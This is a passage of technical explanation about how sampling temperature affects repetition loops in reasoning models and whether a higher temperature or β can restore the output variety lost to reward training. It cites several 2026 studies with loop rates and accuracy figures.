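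Temperature strongly affects how long a loop lasts. Suppose each token that continues a 30-token loop has a 99% probability. At T = 1, the model has a 0.2% chance of still being in the loop after 20 repetitions. If the remaining 1% belongs to a single alternative token, cooling to T = 0.5 raises this chance to 94%, and with greedy decoding the loop never ends. Real loops are harder to leave than the one in this example, because the probability of repeating rises as the loop continues. *LoopGuard* (2026) also describes such loops as self-reinforcing.

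According to *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026), earlier research offers two broad explanations for why models repeat themselves. One is repetition in the training text, and the other is circuits in the network that copy earlier text. These explanations may overlap, because repeated training text also affects how the circuits develop.

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that most makers of reasoning models recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1. This is consistent with Google's warning about looping at low temperatures. But Pipis and colleagues call raising the temperature a stopgap because it doesn't correct the learning errors. At high temperatures, the OpenThinker3 models largely stopped looping but still wrote much longer answers than their teacher.

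Raising the temperature can reduce looping in heavily compressed models, but not always. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026), a version of Qwen3-32B stored with about 2 bits per weight looped in 28.8% of its answers with greedy decoding and 18.0% at T = 0.6. Accuracy rose from 60.6% to 65.0%, and the average answer became 29% shorter. The equally compressed 8-billion-parameter version looped in almost every answer at both settings, and its accuracy was only 16% to 17%.

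Commercial models loop too, though generally less than open ones. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) tested them on problems that include demanding arithmetic. Most models outside the Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 series had a loop rate above 15% on the numerical problems, and numerical loops persisted even at T = 1. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the problems were chosen to expose loops, so these rates don't estimate how often current models loop in ordinary use.

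### Can a higher temperature restore lost variety?

In theory, raising T moves the probabilities towards an even spread over all possible texts, nearly all of which are meaningless. This doesn't undo reward training, whereas raising β does, by moving the tilted policy back towards the reference policy.

In the running example, the policy gives C 91% of the time at β = 0.25. Raising the temperature applied to whole answers to 4 changes the probabilities of A, B and C to 0.14, 0.30 and 0.55. Raising β to 1 instead changes them to 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21, which is much closer to the reference policy's 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Mixing the trained model with its reference, as in Liu and colleagues' method, can approximate the change in β without retraining.

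When collapse is severe, the temperature needed to restore variety is also impractical. If reward training has made one answer 10⁴³ times as probable as an equally good alternative, the temperature applied to whole answers must reach about 22 for the alternative to appear once for every 100 appearances of the first. The model would be choosing words almost at random long before it reached that temperature.

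In the closest experimental test, Zhang and colleagues gave their reward-trained Qwen3-4B 256 attempts at each of 120 AIME problems. It solved 58.3% of them at least once at T = 0.4, 61.4% at T = 0.6 and 59.1% at T = 0.8. Their hybrid of the base and trained models, which uses the trained model's top token only where the two disagree, solved 67.5%. Using the base model for most tokens therefore recovered more useful variety than changing the trained model's temperature, although they didn't test temperatures above 0.8.

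For creative writing, most available measurements are of quality. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem*, ten models with 1 to 120 billion parameters wrote stories of 16,000 tokens, and a judge scored successive passages. At T = 1, the score fell from about 5 at the start to about 2.5 by the end, regardless of the decoder's filter. At higher temperatures, the text turned into "word salad" with some filters, while top-nσ kept quality about the same as at T = 1. This doesn't show that higher temperatures made the stories more varied, because a strict filter also removes unusual choices.

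Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether a higher temperature restores the variety that reward training removes from open-ended writing. Such a test would compare a model before and after reward training at several temperatures, and measure variety among answers of similar quality so that nonsense doesn't count as variety.
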